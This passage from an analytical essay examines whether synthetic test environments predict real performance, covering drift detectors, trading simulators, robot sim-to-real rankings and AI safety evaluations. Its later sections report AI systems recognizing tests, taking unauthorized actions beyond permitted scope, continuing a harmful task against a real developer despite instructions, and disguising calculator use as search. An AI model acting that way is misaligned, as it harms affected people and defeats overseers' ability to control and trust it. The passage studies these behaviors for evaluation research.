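Each change was either sudden or gradual. In a gradual change, the chance that an example was altered rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 examples. Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 drift detectors in 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. Most of the detectors monitor the errors of a classifier that keeps learning. The F1 score below combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes that were detected. A perfect score is 1.

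| Detector, sudden changes | Filtered inputs | Reordered inputs | Rarer class | Swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ABCD | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GMA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ABCD(X), which sees only inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent, but their scores were low. The main results are average ranks, which don't show this. GMA had the best average rank for gradual filtering, even though only about 7% of its alarms there were correct. It found every change because it raised alarms almost constantly.

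ABCD(X) detected reordered inputs almost perfectly but missed changes in the labels. It could not have detected swapped labels, because swapping them leaves the inputs unchanged. Cerqueira and colleagues give the same explanation for its misses when one class became rarer, but this is less convincing, because dropping examples of one class usually changes the mix of inputs too. ABCD(X) also missed nearly all the filtering, which changes the inputs directly, so its failures were partly due to a lack of sensitivity.

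Gradual changes were harder for most detectors, even though an alarm counted as correct for twice as long. Cerqueira and colleagues also tested 12 of the detectors on three fully synthetic generators. SEED, STEPD and ABCD again did best overall, so the ranking roughly carried over from one kind of data to the other. But the effect of gradual change was reversed, with higher scores for gradual changes than for sudden ones in 32 of 36 comparisons.

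This method shuffles the data, which removes their order in time. Electricity prices have daily and seasonal patterns, so a classifier's errors on the original data tend to come in clusters. Suppose each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step. The variance of an average error rate is then about three times as large as it would be with independent errors. A detector set to raise an alarm at three standard errors, calculated as if the errors were independent, would raise it at only 1.7 true standard errors. The chance of a false alarm at any one check would rise from 0.3% to about 8%. Tests on shuffled data can therefore make a detector look much more reliable than it would be on the data in their original order.

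Leaving the data in order would cause a different problem. The data may contain real changes that nobody has logged, and an alarm at one of these changes would be counted as a false alarm.

### Changing only the execution rules

Xue tested twelve trading policies in a synthetic market, five based on language models and seven on simple rules. All of them traded the same price paths under six sets of execution rules. Under the near-ideal rules, every order filled immediately and completely at the closing price. Under the default rules, orders filled one step later, large orders might be only partly filled, and trading moved the price.

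Xue ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio under near-ideal and default rules, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The rankings had a τ of 0.82 in a calm market but only 0.21 in a volatile market with two assets, where about 40% of the pairs changed order. The top five policies were all simple under the near-ideal rules, while four of the top five used language models under the default rules.

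Anyone who saw only one of these rankings could have drawn a conclusion about language models that depended on how the simulator filled orders. Neither ranking shows that one group trades better, because the policies' scores were close and their margins of error overlapped. Each Sharpe ratio came from only 12 returns, so moving one trade by a step could change it noticeably. When Xue ranked the policies by total return, τ in the volatile market was 0.70.

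Rankings were more stable with more assets. With 11 policies in the volatile market, τ was 0.24 for two assets, 0.71 for both three and five, and 0.85 for ten. The margins of error are wide here too, so the low agreement with two assets may be close to a worst case. Xue tested only the simple rules on real prices, where τ was between 0.71 and 0.90.

The execution rules also affected the language models' decisions. Although the price paths were fixed, a late order left the model with a different portfolio, which could change its next decision. In a smaller group of nine policies, τ was 0.44 when the policies made new decisions under the default rules and 0.56 when Xue replayed their original decisions. Most of the reordering therefore occurred even when the agents' decisions stayed the same.

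### Whether synthetic and real rankings agree

Running the same agents in synthetic and real environments directly tests whether their ranking carries over, and the results vary a great deal. *C-World* (2026) ran language-model agents on 50 tasks with live services and with synthetic copies of them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.883. *SPBench* (2026) used synthetic and field data to compare programs that clean up seismic recordings. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.73 for removing random noise, 0.49 for filling gaps and 0.38 for suppressing surface waves. For filling gaps, none of the three best methods on synthetic data was among the three best on field data.

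A synthetic benchmark can be reliable for some comparisons but not others. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Synthetic questions ranked different retrieval settings much as human-written questions did, but ranked the language models inconsistently. This may be because GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions in a way that favored its own style.

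*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also tested whether a diagnosis made in simulation holds on real robots. It ran five robot policies on nine tabletop tasks, both on real robots and in three simulators. The tests changed the lighting and image quality, the wording of instructions, the layout of the objects, or the objects themselves. Each policy's results are scaled so that the change that hurt it least scores 0 and the change that hurt it most scores 1. The table gives the averages.

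| | Vision | Wording | Layout | New objects | Average rank correlation with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 | |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.700 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested | 0.400 |

Only REALM put the four changes in the right order. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on layout, although unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem on real robots. SIMPLER had no test for unfamiliar objects, so it could not have revealed that problem.

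The rank correlations are uncertain. Two unrelated rankings of five policies have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. VLA-Arena's average correlation of 0.575 is far from its correlations for both changes in wording (1.0) and changes in vision (0.0).

Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the range of conditions compared. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt specific real scenes in simulation, with the objects in the same positions. The simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, though most simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *AnyRank* (2026) used larger and more varied sets of starting conditions and found that existing simulators predicted real performance only weakly. In one of its comparisons, the overall correlation was high mostly because of a single policy, and the other policies were hard to rank.

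In that comparison, a separate set of 20 evaluations per policy from the original robot dataset did no better. Real data are noisy too, so we shouldn't expect a synthetic ranking to match a real one more closely than two real rankings match each other. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) similarly notes that when a study of drift detectors uses only three real datasets, the choice of datasets can decide which of two detectors appears better.

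### Agents that recognize a test

Unlike a drift detector, a language model may recognize that its data are synthetic and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier runs and asked whether each came from a test. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the runs from standard tests, depending on the type of test, and wrongly labeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

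It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion made it more careful, tests would underestimate how often it acts unsafely in real use. But the runs where it suspected a test may have involved more obvious hazards, which would make the model both more suspicious and more careful. In at least one run, the model reasoned that the situation was a test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the instruction anyway. *Propensity Inference* (2026) looked for an effect of this recognition on unauthorized actions and found no strong evidence either way.

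Recognizing a test can also have the opposite effect, if a model treats harmful actions as acceptable because nothing is real. In simulated security exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it often took actions outside the permitted scope. The institute's report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), warns against assuming that this belief caused the actions. The model sometimes described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, so its claims that the results were fabricated may have been a justification for actions it would have taken anyway.

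In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 alignment tests. Anthropic's newer models took far fewer unauthorized actions than its Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be safer or better at recognizing the tests, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

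An experiment could test whether an artificial setting affects a model's behavior by keeping the task the same and changing only how artificial the setting looks. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) does part of this. It took 50 real coding sessions, recreated each in simulation from the user's first message, and compared the copies with the originals for realism. If a model behaved differently in convincing and unconvincing copies of the same session, the setting would be the likely reason.

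### Testing an explanation on a real failure

Even if rankings carried over perfectly, they wouldn't show why a particular agent failed in the real world. An investigator can test an explanation by returning to the record of the failure, changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Järviniemi and colleagues did this after a real incident in July 2026. During a security test that could, by mistake, affect outsiders, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions against a real software developer. It stated that the developer was a simulated character, so a natural explanation is that it acted on a mistaken belief.

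The researchers restarted the run from a summary of its earlier steps and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real. With about four of these pieces, the model usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person. But when left to carry on with the task, it continued in every sample, even with all 16, so the mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. An explicit instruction not to proceed had much more effect, though the model still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

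The researchers suspect that the model's reasoning was biased toward finishing the task, but they describe their evidence for how training might have caused this as indirect. For safety, their replays also used simulated tool responses, so a model that noticed this might have behaved differently than it did in the incident. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often.

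### Calibration, families of generators and ruling causes out

Defenders of synthetic environments answer these problems in several ways, such as calibrating the environment to real data. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. From these new replies, they predicted how often the new model would misbehave after release in each of 20 categories. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

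That figure is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more useful where rates changed, giving the better estimate in eight of the 11 categories that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation's largest error was 21-fold. It predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Without that difference, the largest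 error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

Calibration can also improve rankings. In REALM, a small amount of extra training in the simulator raised the policies' average rank correlation with real robots from 0.700 to 0.875. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reconstructed real scenes from images, and the same policy did better in simulation and on the real robot in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the ninth, the policy that did slightly better on the real robot (40% success against 35%) did much worse in simulation (37.5% against 73.75%).

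Another answer is to test agents on a family of generators and keep only the conclusions that hold across it, as Xue did by varying the execution rules and the number of assets. The choice of family matters. *GraphUniverse* (2025) generates artificial networks, and its rankings of models agreed well with rankings on six real datasets. Rankings from an earlier generator, GraphWorld, agreed poorly, with some negative correlations. *Synthics* (2026) generates data that resemble problems in physics, and these data ranked the settings of a learning program almost as real data did. Pure noise gave a ranking unrelated to the real one, so a null environment can't show which of several working agents is best.

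Every environment in a family can also omit the same condition. An evaluator could draw thousands of values for β, the signal's variance and the noise without ever producing a late order. Hiding the exact parameters from developers, as in the audit of trading workflows, doesn't fix this either.

The strongest case for synthetic environments is that they can rule out explanations. Null worlds and planted signals can do this even if real markets look nothing like them. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) fills an artificial internet with invented people and events, so an agent can't answer from memory, and then changes only the top search result. It presents this setup as a complement to tests on the real web.

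Passing a test rules out much less than failing one does, which is why *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* describes its audit as a stress test rather than a certification.

A generator can also show which real records would distinguish between explanations. Once the trading environment includes late orders, the evaluator can simulate both explanations for the payoff of −0.5, which produce different records. If β has fallen to zero, the signal no longer correlates with the next return. If the orders are late, that correlation is unchanged, and the agent's position at each step matches the previous signal. The owner can check the correlation and the positions in the broker's records before deciding whether to retire the signal.
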